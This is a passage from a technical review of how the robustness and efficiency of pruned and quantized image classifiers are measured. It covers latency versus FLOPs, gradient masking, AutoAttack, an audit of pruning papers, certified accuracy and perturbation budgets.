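Counting the positions of the remaining weights also shrinks the gain from quantization. Going from 32 bits to 8 at the same sparsity is a fourfold saving under the formula, but only about 2.5-fold with positions included and 1% of the weights left. Including positions probably changes the order of the pruned networks on the plot very little, since they all need them, but it changes their comparison with the dense network a lot, because a dense network has no positions to store. The positions in real networks may also be less random than this calculation assumes, in which case a good code could store them in fewer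 bits.

### Why fewer operations may not save time

Latency is the time between giving a classifier a picture and getting a label. Throughput is the number of pictures it labels per second. A server that processes 100 pictures together in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but each user waits a full second. A car's camera needs low latency, while a company sorting a photo archive cares about throughput.

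The number of weights can be a very poor guide to either. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process the patches together. Dehghani and colleagues measured one such network with patches of different sizes:

| Patch size | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Milliseconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16×16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32×32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
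| 64×64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The network with the most weights is the fastest, 65 times as fast as the one with the fewest. FLOPs track speed much better here, but they don't account for the order in which the work has to happen. Dehghani and colleagues compared a transformer of 48 layers with a shallower, wider one of similar size and FLOPs. The deep one was clearly more accurate for its FLOPs, but not clearly more accurate for its speed. A processor has to compute the layers one after another, but it can do the work inside a wide layer in parallel.

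Unstructured pruning, which sets single weights to zero, doesn't reduce computation if the software keeps the full table of weights. A processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a network with 90% sparsity does the same work as a dense one. To skip the zeros, the software has to store the position of each surviving weight and use it to find the matching input. A dense layer reads numbers in long consecutive runs and multiplies many at once, while the sparse version reads from scattered places in memory. On GPUs and similar chips, fetching a number takes far more time and energy than multiplying it.

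If sparse code performs useful multiply-adds at a fraction e of the dense rate, and the remaining arithmetic is proportional to the number of weights left, the speedup is roughly e/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of weights removed. If e is one-tenth, for illustration, a network with 90% sparsity runs no faster than the dense one, and a network with 99% sparsity runs ten times as fast. The real value of e depends on the chip, the software and the shape of the layers. Very high sparsity may therefore speed up a network even on unsuitable hardware, but the speedup can't be determined from sparsity alone.

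Filter pruning leaves dense layers, so it avoids the bookkeeping that sparse weights require. Halving the filters in two successive layers halves both the input and output channels of the later one, leaving it with a quarter of its weights and multiply-adds. Authors should state whether a pruning percentage refers to filters or weights, because removing 50% of the filters throughout a network removes about 75% of its weights.

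The gains in time are still usually smaller than the gains in size. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), a survey of networks on small hardware, lists a structured pruning method that made a MobileNetV2 three times smaller but 2.2 times faster on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. These results are for ordinary classifiers, and measurements for robust ones are scarce. He and Chen intend their method for edge devices but describe efficiency by the share of weights pruned.

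*ARMOR* (2026) does report times for robust compressed networks, which classify radar images, and its results show that the speedup from pruning depends on the chip. On a GPU, pruning channels had a limited effect on latency, because it leaves irregular layer sizes that GPU libraries handle inefficiently. Some networks that were only quantized ran faster than those that were also pruned. Pruning helped a great deal on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange, because the design matched its computing units to the pruned network. This FPGA version was up to 2.4 times as fast as pruned and quantized networks on the GPU, and up to 8.5 times as fast as those on an ordinary processor.

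Pruning weights in a fixed pattern is a compromise between pruning single weights and pruning whole filters. Some Nvidia GPUs support a 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores a fixed number of weights per group and uses two bits to locate each one. It skips only half the multiplications, so the pattern can at most double the speed. A robust network with 99% sparsity therefore gains no more speed from this hardware than one with 50%, and it gains none unless its zeros fit the pattern.

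Low-rank factorization can also reduce operations without saving time. Dehghani and colleagues cite work in which it cut FLOPs by 75%, and other work in which factorized networks ran slower on GPUs because GPU libraries are better suited to one large multiplication than to several small ones. ATMC represents the weights W as UV + C, with all three matrices sparse, so it combines the difficulties of factorization and irregular sparsity. A device can apply the three matrices separately, which requires three irregular multiplications, or compute W in advance and lose much of the sparsity. Ten nonzero entries in a column of U and ten in the matching row of V can produce a hundred nonzero entries in W. Gui and colleagues designed the compression for size alone and acknowledge that removing weights in groups might be better for fast inference.

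### Simulated and real integers

Quantization has its own gap between the reported network and the one a device runs. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, give the usual rule for turning a number r into an integer and back:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(r/s) - z, \qquad \hat r = s(q + z).$$

Here, s is the width of one step and z shifts the scale. If weights run from −1 to 1 and z is 0, 8 bits give a step of 2/255, or 0.0078. A weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 64, which converts back to 0.502.

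Simulated quantization rounds each number this way and immediately converts it back, so all the multiplications still use 32-bit floating-point numbers. It shows roughly how rounding affects accuracy, but saves no time or memory while the network runs. A deployed integer network keeps the integers, multiplies and adds them directly, and rescales the results. *Large Models for Small Devices* reports one case in which 8-bit quantization cut the latency of several image classifiers by 67% on one small device and 55% on another, and cut storage by over 70%.

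Researchers often attack the simulated version of a quantized network because its gradients are easier to get. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which is useless to an attack like PGD, so simulations use an approximate slope instead. The simulated and deployed versions can also give different predictions. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) compared the two on networks that classify brain signals, using Nvidia's TensorRT software for the deployed version. The predictions matched in 95–98% of cases, on clean and attacked inputs. Some of the disagreements may cancel out in the accuracy figures, but 2–5% is large compared with FlyingBird's 0.41-point lead over HARP at 95% sparsity. A lead that small between simulated networks may disappear when they are deployed.

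Thorsteinsson and colleagues point out that halving the number of bits also isn't the same as 50% sparsity, because every weight still takes part in the computation. To compare the two kinds of compression, they chose settings with similar clean accuracy, 80% sparsity and 8 bits. That is reasonable for a study of robustness, but it doesn't make the networks equally efficient. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by a factor of four, while 80% sparsity cuts it by a factor of at least five. Their quantized networks use integer arithmetic at inference, but the paper reports times only for training.

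### Energy

The energy used per image is the average power multiplied by the processing time. *ARMOR* reports one GPU measurement of 0.972 milliseconds and 70 millijoules per image, which implies an average power of about 72 watts. A slower chip can use less energy per image if it draws far less power. The study's FPGA was up to 33 times as energy-efficient as the GPU and 170 times as energy-efficient as the CPU, much larger advantages than it had in speed.

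A battery also has to power the rest of the device. Suppose a camera wakes every ten seconds and uses 10 millijoules for classification, while everything else draws a constant 5 milliwatts, or 50 millijoules per cycle. Halving the classifier's energy use then extends battery life by only about 9%.

The avian monitoring study measured latency and energy on two small microcontrollers, then calculated whether a device that sleeps between recordings could run for 48 hours without charging. The device wakes every ten seconds and runs the network for as long as it detects sound, so it uses more energy in a noisy forest than in a quiet one, even though each run of the network uses the same amount.

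### When the picture changes the cost

In some networks, the amount of arithmetic in a single run depends on the input. An early-exit network has an extra classifier partway through and stops there if that classifier's confidence is high enough. If this exit comes after 30% of the arithmetic and 80% of pictures leave there, the average is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44% of the arithmetic in a full run. A test set with harder pictures would give a higher average for the same network.

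The early classifier also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who can alter each picture just enough to keep it unsure would raise the computation from 44% to 100% of the full network's, a factor of 2.3. Robust accuracy wouldn't change if the final labels were still correct. A robustness–efficiency plot for such a network therefore needs to show the computation on attacked pictures as well as the accuracy, and the attack that increases computation most may not be the one that lowers accuracy most.

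Ordinary networks can have a weaker form of the same problem. Many of them set negative activations to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping those zeros. An attacker can look for inputs that leave fewer zeros to skip. In *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), one such attack, Sponge-GA, raised the share of nonzero activations in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 from 59% to 62%, and the average energy from 50.57 to 51.22 millijoules, an increase of 1.3%. Some ordinary test pictures used more energy than that. On another network, the attack didn't raise the average energy.

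The reported energy ratios imply that the ResNet-18 would use about 58.4 millijoules if the chip skipped nothing, so even a perfect attack of this kind could raise its energy use by only 15%. The early-exit network in the example could use 127% more energy under attack, because it normally saves much more on easy pictures.

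## How attack strength moves the curve

A network's robust accuracy on a trade-off plot can depend more on the evaluator's choice of attack than on the network. Let T be the true robust accuracy. Let m be the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, although some other change within the budget would fool it. Then

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = T + m.$$

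A stronger attack within the same budget lowers m and leaves T alone. The measured difference between networks A and B is

$$(T_A - T_B) + (m_A - m_B).$$

If the attack misses equally often on both networks, both scores are too high but the gap between them is right. If it misses more often on A, A's score is too high relative to the other network's.

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) tested several attacks on the same networks. Its method rounds the numbers that pass between layers, here to a single bit, and adds a training penalty for layers that enlarge small changes. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method. These are the results, in per cent, for a large network on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255.

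| Training | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 91 | 39 | 1 |
| Ordinary, with Defensive Quantization | 95.9 | 94 | 53 | 4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.6 | 86 | 46 | 44 |
| Adversarial (PGD), with Defensive Quantization | 87.5 | 87 | 53 | 50 |

Switching from FGSM to PGD lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 38 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 2, so a plot drawn with FGSM would lead readers to choose the wrong network. With Defensive Quantization, ordinary and adversarial training both give 53% accuracy under FGSM. Ordinary training also gives 8.4 points more clean accuracy at the same size, so it would dominate on that plot. Under PGD, its accuracy is 4%, compared with 50% for adversarial training.

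Lin and colleagues nevertheless used FGSM for their main comparison of bit widths. With ordinary quantization, accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at five bits and 9.0% at one bit. With a strong enough penalty, accuracy stayed near 50% at every width. None of these networks was adversarially trained, and PGD cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 1%, so the curves mostly show how often FGSM fails. The 6-point lead under PGD after adversarial training is much better evidence for the method.

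Weak attacks may also explain some of the disagreement in early work on pruning. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the two studies with the most evidence that pruning alone improves robustness reported no PGD results. In an earlier experiment that did use PGD, neither the pruned nor the original networks withstood the attack without adversarial training.

### More steps, more restarts, a different loss

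FGSM takes a single step, which may fail to fool the classifier if the slope of the loss changes along the way. PGD recalculates the slope after each step, but it needs enough steps to cross the permitted range. A budget of 8 lets each pixel value move up or down by 8, so the range is 16 wide. Lin and colleagues used ten steps of size 1 with this budget, so a value that started more than 2 below its original level couldn't reach the upper edge.

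The loss may also have several peaks, and a single run usually climbs only one of them, so evaluators run the attack from different random starting points and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

Adding steps or restarts to an attack has diminishing returns. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested a pruning method of the same name, which learns which weights matter most for robust accuracy. The paper's standard attack used 50 steps and 10 restarts. As the number of steps rose to 1,000, further increases eventually made almost no difference. Raising the restarts to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points for a VGG16 network with 95% sparsity and by 0.7 points for the dense original.

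AutoAttack, which searches in several ways, lowered the scores much further. The dense network fell from 51.9% to 48.3% and the pruned one from 48.7% to 44.8%. (The paper gives the second drop as 3.7 points, although its figures imply 3.9.) Pruning lowered the score by a similar amount under both attacks, 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack. For this pair, the curve measured with PGD was too high, but its slope was about right.

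Changing the loss can help when more steps or restarts don't. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss, whose slope depends on the probabilities that the network gives to the labels. Suppose the correct label's score is 30 higher than that of its nearest rival. The rival's probability is then about 10⁻¹³, so the slope is tiny, but PGD uses only its sign. Multiplying all the scores by four wouldn't change the network's labels, but the lead would be 120 and the rival's probability about 10⁻⁵², which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The slope would then be zero and have no sign, so PGD wouldn't move, however many steps or restarts it had.

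### What AutoAttack adds

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four.

The first is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, continuing from the best point found so far. This guards against a poor choice of step size, but the attack still uses the cross-entropy loss.

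The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by four changes the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same and large scores can't hide the slope. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time, which on CIFAR-10 means nine searches per picture. This can find a weakness towards "frog" when the first search got stuck on the way to "deer".

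The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. It treats the boundary as locally flat, steps towards it, and then tries to shrink the change. The attack succeeds if this change fits within the budget.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the picture at random and keeps an alteration if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification. It usually needs many more tries than a gradient-based attack, but it still works when the gradients are useless.

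If a network's gradients mislead attacks, AutoAttack may have to rely almost entirely on Square Attack, which has a limited number of queries. An AutoAttack score is therefore still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack's set of attacks is also fixed in advance, so someone who proposes an unusual defence should add attacks designed for it.

### Gradient masking in quantized networks

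Because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, evaluators need a substitute slope to attack a quantized network through its gradients. The usual choice is the straight-through estimator, which Lin and colleagues write as

$$y = x + \mathrm{stop}\big[Q(x) - x\big],$$

where Q rounds the activation x, and "stop" tells the computer to treat the bracket as a constant when it works out slopes. The two x terms cancel in the forward calculation and leave Q(x), so the network still rounds. In the slope calculation, y seems to change exactly as fast as x.

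The substitute slope is only a guess. If it points the wrong way, the attack fails and the network looks more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking. Evaluators can check for it with a transfer attack, in which they alter pictures to fool a different network and then test the original network on them. Anyone with full access to a network can also use a transfer attack, so if it does more damage than the direct attack within the same budget, the direct attack must have missed some changes that fool the network.

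Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, ran this check on networks whose hidden layers use only the values +1 and −1. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and an attack budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained without adversarial training, with 64, 128 and 256 filters in the first layer.

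| Network | Attack | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Direct FGSM | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Full precision | Transferred FGSM | 79 | 78 | 73 |
| Binarized | Direct FGSM | 59 | 70 | 78 |
| Binarized | Transferred FGSM | 46 | 55 | 39 |
| Binarized, with learned scaling | Direct FGSM | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Binarized, with learned scaling | Transferred FGSM | 51 | 56 | 54 |

Under direct attack, the plain binarized networks seem far more robust than the full-precision ones, and their apparent robustness increases with size. Neither pattern holds under the transfer attack. The largest binarized network scores 39% under that attack, half its score under direct attack, even though transfer attacks are normally weaker.

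Galloway and colleagues traced part of the masking to large scores, which were about four times as large in their 64-filter binarized network as in the full-precision one. Multiplying the activations by a small learned number corrected this. The direct attack then cut the largest network's accuracy to 16%, about the same as at full precision.

They also tried choosing some of the weights' signs at random each time the network ran, so that each step of an attack faced a slightly different network. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, reduced one such network's accuracy to 71% after 100 steps, the figure given in their conclusion. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 38%. Even that overstates robustness, because it is only the share of images for which the search failed. The attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so a perfect search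 would always succeed, if necessary by turning the picture into a different digit.

Another option is to attack without the substitute slope. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) proposes attacks designed for networks with weights of +1 and −1.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent masking either. Lin and colleagues rebuilt a defence that Rakin and colleagues proposed in 2018, which passes activations through tanh before rounding them. Tanh is almost flat away from zero, so it can hide slopes even before rounding. Lin and colleagues compared the defence with full precision and with ReLU6, a simpler function that cuts activations off at 0 and 6. All the networks were ResNet18s adversarially trained with PGD, and the quantized ones used two bits.

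| Activations | Clean | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network's accuracy is 20 points higher than the full-precision network's under direct attack but 4 points lower under transfer attack. Its true robust accuracy can't exceed 61.57% and may be far lower, since the full-precision network also scores 15 points higher under transfer attack than under direct attack. The ReLU6 network shows no sign of gradient masking and no gain in robustness.

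Their own method passes this check, because direct PGD lowers its accuracy far more than transferred PGD does. But their CIFAR-10 results contradict their claim that Defensive Quantization consistently improves accuracy under transfer attacks. With ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under transferred PGD was 50% with Defensive Quantization and 64% without it.

A more recent test shows masking in 8-bit networks, which are much closer to what companies deploy. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinary and quantized ResNets that recognize office objects. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the ordinary ResNet18's accuracy from 88.61% to 14.23% at a light setting and to zero at a heavy one. The quantized copy's accuracy fell from 88.26% to 87.90% at both settings. These percentages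 fit a test set of 281 pictures, which would mean the attack changed the result for only one.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. Their software couldn't calculate gradients for quantized networks, so they left out PGD and several other attacks. They did run one gradient-free attack, which adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake. At its heavy setting, the quantized ResNet18 fell to 44.84%, against 31.67% for the original. Quantization helped two of the five ResNets under this attack and hurt the other three. The Carlini-Wagner scores, by contrast, would suggest that it made all five almost invulnerable.

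A simple further test would be to attack the original network and then test its 8-bit copy on the altered pictures. The two have nearly the same weights, so many of the pictures should be misclassified by both. But because the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, the evaluator would have to push each picture a little further past the decision boundary to allow for rounding.

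### An audit of pruning papers

Piras and colleagues examined the original evaluations of 26 adversarial pruning methods. All 26 used PGD, and three ran it for fewer than ten steps. Only about a third used AutoAttack (the paper's text counts nine, while its table marks ten), though a few of the methods are older than AutoAttack. In some evaluations, AutoAttack was run on only a few selected networks, and PGD on the rest.

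Piras and colleagues then compared published PGD scores with the AutoAttack scores from their own benchmark. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the PGD score first, the AutoAttack score second and the gap in brackets. The gaps are recalculated from the scores because the paper misprints some gaps.

| Method | Removed | Sparsity | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
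| RADMM | Weights | 93.75%, retested at 90% | 47.00 / 43.68 (3.32) | 45.00 / 39.92 (5.08) |
| RobustBird | Weights | 90% | 49.09 / 43.35 (5.74) | 47.09 / 41.62 (5.47) |
| RobustBird | Weights | 95% | 47.53 / 44.60 (2.93) | – |
| TwinRep | Weights | 90% | 49.30 / 42.93 (6.37) | – |
| TwinRep | Weights | 95% | 47.10 / 41.47 (5.63) | – |
| FlyingBird | Weights | 90% | 50.97 / 46.49 (4.48) | 48.45 / 43.95 (4.50) |
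| FlyingBird | Weights | 95% | 49.62 / 46.10 (3.52) | – |
| RADMM | Filters | 50% | 45.00 / 42.68 (2.32) | 42.00 / 39.67 (2.33) |
| RADMM | Filters | 75% | 44.00 / 40.79 (3.21) | 41.00 / 37.74 (3.26) |
| RADMM | Filters | 93.75%, retested at 90% | 39.00 / 37.30 (1.70) | 35.00 / 31.79 (3.21) |
| TwinRep | Filters | 50% | 48.60 / 45.58 (3.02) | – |

The published score is higher in all 17 comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.4 points and by 3.9 on average. Piras and colleagues conclude that the original papers overestimated robustness. But they had trained the networks again, so each gap has two parts:

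$$\underbrace{(\text{PGD}_{\text{old}} - \text{AA}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{stronger attack}} + \underbrace{(\text{AA}_{\text{old}} - \text{AA}_{\text{new}})}_{\text{different network}}$$

where AA is the AutoAttack score, and "old" and "new" refer to the original network and the retrained one.

The second part can be large. The benchmark had a 15-point shortfall for RST, and HARP's results differed by 4 points between two AutoAttack studies. The second part could also have the same sign in every row, because people often get worse results from someone else's code than its inventor did.

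Retraining appears to have affected the RobustBird results. In the original paper, robust accuracy on ResNet18 fell by 1.56 points between 90% and 95% sparsity, but in the benchmark it rose by 1.25 points. If AutoAttack lowers the score by the same amount at both sparsities, the 2.81-point difference between these changes must come from differences between the original and retrained networks.

RADMM's original networks scored higher than the retested ones even though they had fewer weights left, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The gaps in those rows may therefore understate the overestimation.

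The *HYDRA* experiment isolates the effect of the stronger attack, because Sehwag and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks. The drop was 3.6 to 3.9 points, close to the audit's average gap of 3.9. The stronger attack alone could therefore account for most of the average gap, especially since many papers used a weaker PGD than the 50 steps and 10 restarts in *HYDRA*. But this is one method on one architecture, so it is weak evidence about any single row. Separating the two parts would require running AutoAttack on the original saved networks, which Piras and colleagues invite the inventors to submit.

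The ranking changes less than the scores do. FlyingBird leads TwinRep and RobustBird on ResNet18 at both sparsities in both sets of scores. At 90% sparsity, its lead over TwinRep grows from 1.67 points to 3.56. TwinRep and RobustBird swap places at that sparsity, but they are less than half a point apart in each set.

### Certified accuracy: a bound from below

An attack that fails proves nothing about the changes it didn't try. Certification covers all of them at once, by proving that no change within the budget can alter the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For the same network and budget,

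$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

One common method is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of values that each part of the network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, where x may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) = −0.1 and 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. Each layer's ranges are used to compute the next layer's, up to the final scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the picture is certified. The method treats values such as x and y as independent, although both may depend on the same pixels. The ranges are therefore often too wide, and the method can fail to certify a picture that no attack could cause the network to misclassify.

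Sehwag and colleagues measured certified accuracy for networks pruned with HYDRA. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain are two ways of training networks so that proofs of this kind succeed more often. The results are for CIFAR-10, in per cent, with an attack result for comparison:

| Measure | Network | Budget | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, CROWN-IBP | Small, 2.5 million weights | 2/255 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
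| Certified, MixTrain | Small, 2.5 million weights | 2/255 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 45.3 | 35.3 |
| Certified, randomized smoothing | VGG16, 15.3 million weights | 2/255 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| Accuracy under PGD | VGG16, 15.3 million weights | 8/255 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

The PGD row doesn't give an upper limit for the rows above it, because its budget is four times as large and its networks were trained differently. The certified scores for VGG16 are higher than the attack scores only because their budget is much smaller.

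With CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, certified accuracy rises when pruning removes 90% of the weights. The pruned networks may be more robust, or they may only be easier to certify. In interval propagation, the width of a unit's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so removing weights tends to narrow the range.

A high ratio of certified to clean accuracy can also mislead. At 99% sparsity, one of the smallest networks, pruned by removing the smallest weights, had 10.0% clean accuracy and 10.0% certified accuracy. A useless classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label gets the same scores, because no attack can change its answer.

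Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the picture can't change the result. The certificate is statistical because the margin is estimated from a sample, and Sehwag and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

The efficiency axis should include the computation that smoothing requires. Sehwag and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose a label and 10,000 to certify it. They removed the same share of weights from every layer, so at 99% sparsity one run of the pruned network needs about a hundredth of the dense network's multiply-adds. Choosing a label therefore takes about as much arithmetic as one run of the dense network, and certifying it takes about as much as 100 runs.

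## Which perturbations count: budget, norm and natural corruptions

Robust accuracy applies only to the set of image changes used to measure it. The evaluator chooses the maximum size of the changes and their kind, such as a small shift in every pixel value, a large shift in a few, or a natural corruption like fog. A network that leads at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm may fall behind under a different size or kind of change.

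### Robust accuracy at every budget

For each test picture i, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, with $d_i = 0$ if the network already gets it wrong. With N pictures, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The robustness curve plots R against ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

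PGD and AutoAttack search within a fixed budget, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack estimates $d_i$ for each picture, so one run gives the whole curve. For example, if five pictures have smallest changes of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

Such an attack uses the slope of the loss to choose the direction of the change. It shrinks the change if the altered picture already fools the network and enlarges it otherwise. One of the attacks that Shen and colleagues used works this way. Piras and colleagues chose another, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, for their benchmark. They first tuned its settings for each pruned network on 2,048 pictures, then attacked the remaining pictures. As with any attack, the measured curve is an upper limit on robust accuracy at every ε.

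Full curves are rare in this field. Of the 26 adversarial pruning methods in the survey, only HYDRA was originally evaluated at a few separate budgets, using PGD.

### Three pruning methods that change places

Piras and colleagues drew robustness curves on CIFAR-10 for HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA. HARP is the most robust at small budgets. FlyingBird usually leads in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA leads at larger budgets. ("Usually", because at 99% sparsity HARP beats FlyingBird at 8/255 under AutoAttack.)

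The ResNet18 scores given earlier imply the first crossing. At 95% sparsity, HARP is about six points ahead of FlyingBird on clean images but 0.41 points behind at ε = 8/255. If those scores are exact, the robustness curves must cross somewhere between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255. A plot of clean against robust accuracy shows only those two points from each curve.

HYDRA's later lead is harder to see in the table, but the narrowing gap suggests it. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA trails HARP by 6.64 points on clean images but by only 2.06 points at 8/255. If the gap kept closing at the same average rate, HYDRA would overtake HARP at about 12/255. This is only a rough estimate, because real curves bend.

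A frontier drawn at one ε ranks methods for that ε only. One network is at least as accurate as another at every budget only if its whole curve lies on or above the other's. FlyingBird's window includes the budget at which researchers normally test, but a real attacker may not stay inside that window.

The average of $d_i$, the smallest change that makes a network misclassify image $i$, equals the area under the network's robustness curve. Curves with equal areas can cross, so two networks with the same average can rank differently at different budgets. Suppose $d_i$ is 2/255 for half of one network's images and 14/255 for the other half, while it is 8/255 for all of another network's images. Both averages are 8/255. At a budget of 5/255, the first network's accuracy is 50% and the second's is 100%. At 10/255, the first network's accuracy is still 50%, but the second's has fallen to zero.

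### Why budgets differ between datasets

The usual aim is a budget that leaves the content of the picture intact but is large enough to separate good defences from bad ones. The right number depends on the pictures. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, so a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the dark parts below 0.3 and the light parts above 0.7. A person can still read the digit. That budget is more than nine times 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, and it could wipe out the contrast between a frog and the leaves behind it. (Even 8/255 can make some CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.)

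For ImageNet, researchers commonly use ε = 4/255. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In the weighted-sum example from the background section, an attack on n inputs changes the score by εmn, so with the same ε and average weight m, the change would be 49 times as large. Weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs, but even if they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the change is still seven times as large. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so the nearest wrong label may be very close.

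Networks without a defence have to be compared at much smaller budgets still. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinary and quantized ImageNet classifiers at three budgets. Accuracy was almost zero at the two larger ones, so they mainly compared the networks at the smallest, 0.5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it can't hold a half-step change. An attacker would need access to the numbers after the device had decoded the file, which makes the threat rather artificial.

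### Why budgets differ between norms

If $\delta_j$ is the change to the j-th value in the picture, the three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_j |\delta_j|.$$

The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. For a CIFAR-10 picture with values from 0 to 1:

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
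|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in all 3,072 values | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 0.5 in a single value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows the change in the second row but not the one in the first. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the change in the first row. Neither budget is stricter in every case, and no conversion factor relates scores under the two.

Labels such as "light" and "heavy" don't help much in comparing attack strengths. Shen and colleagues set their attack strengths by how far each attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18. They called the same Carlini-Wagner setting heavy when testing pruned and distilled networks, and light when testing quantized ones.

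### Testing at a budget the network was not trained for

Adversarial training at one budget lowers the loss for changes up to that size but does not directly lower it for larger ones. The network does at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget, since the attacker has fewer options.

Beyond the training budget, accuracy may fall slowly or collapse. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 and found a sharp drop just above it, while their CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8/255, declined more gradually. A likely reason is that a digit classifier, unlike one for photographs, can learn to treat every pixel value below a threshold as black. This works until the attacker can change pixels enough to cross the threshold.

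Ordinary training is the extreme case, with a training budget of zero. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the ordinarily trained network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images but far less accurate under PGD at 8/255, so their curves of accuracy against ε cross. The same can happen with training budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. If two pruned networks differ in training budget, a plot at any single ε may reflect that difference more than the pruning.

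Changing the norm can be just as serious. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single input value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the largest perturbation used to train a network at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Noise, blur and weather

Most images that confuse a deployed classifier arise without an attacker. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation set, each at five severity levels. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same approach to smaller images.

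A corruption test gives every network the same images instead of searching for each network's weak points as an attack does, so it measures average performance rather than the worst case. The changes are also far larger than in a typical attack. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20/255 per pixel value.

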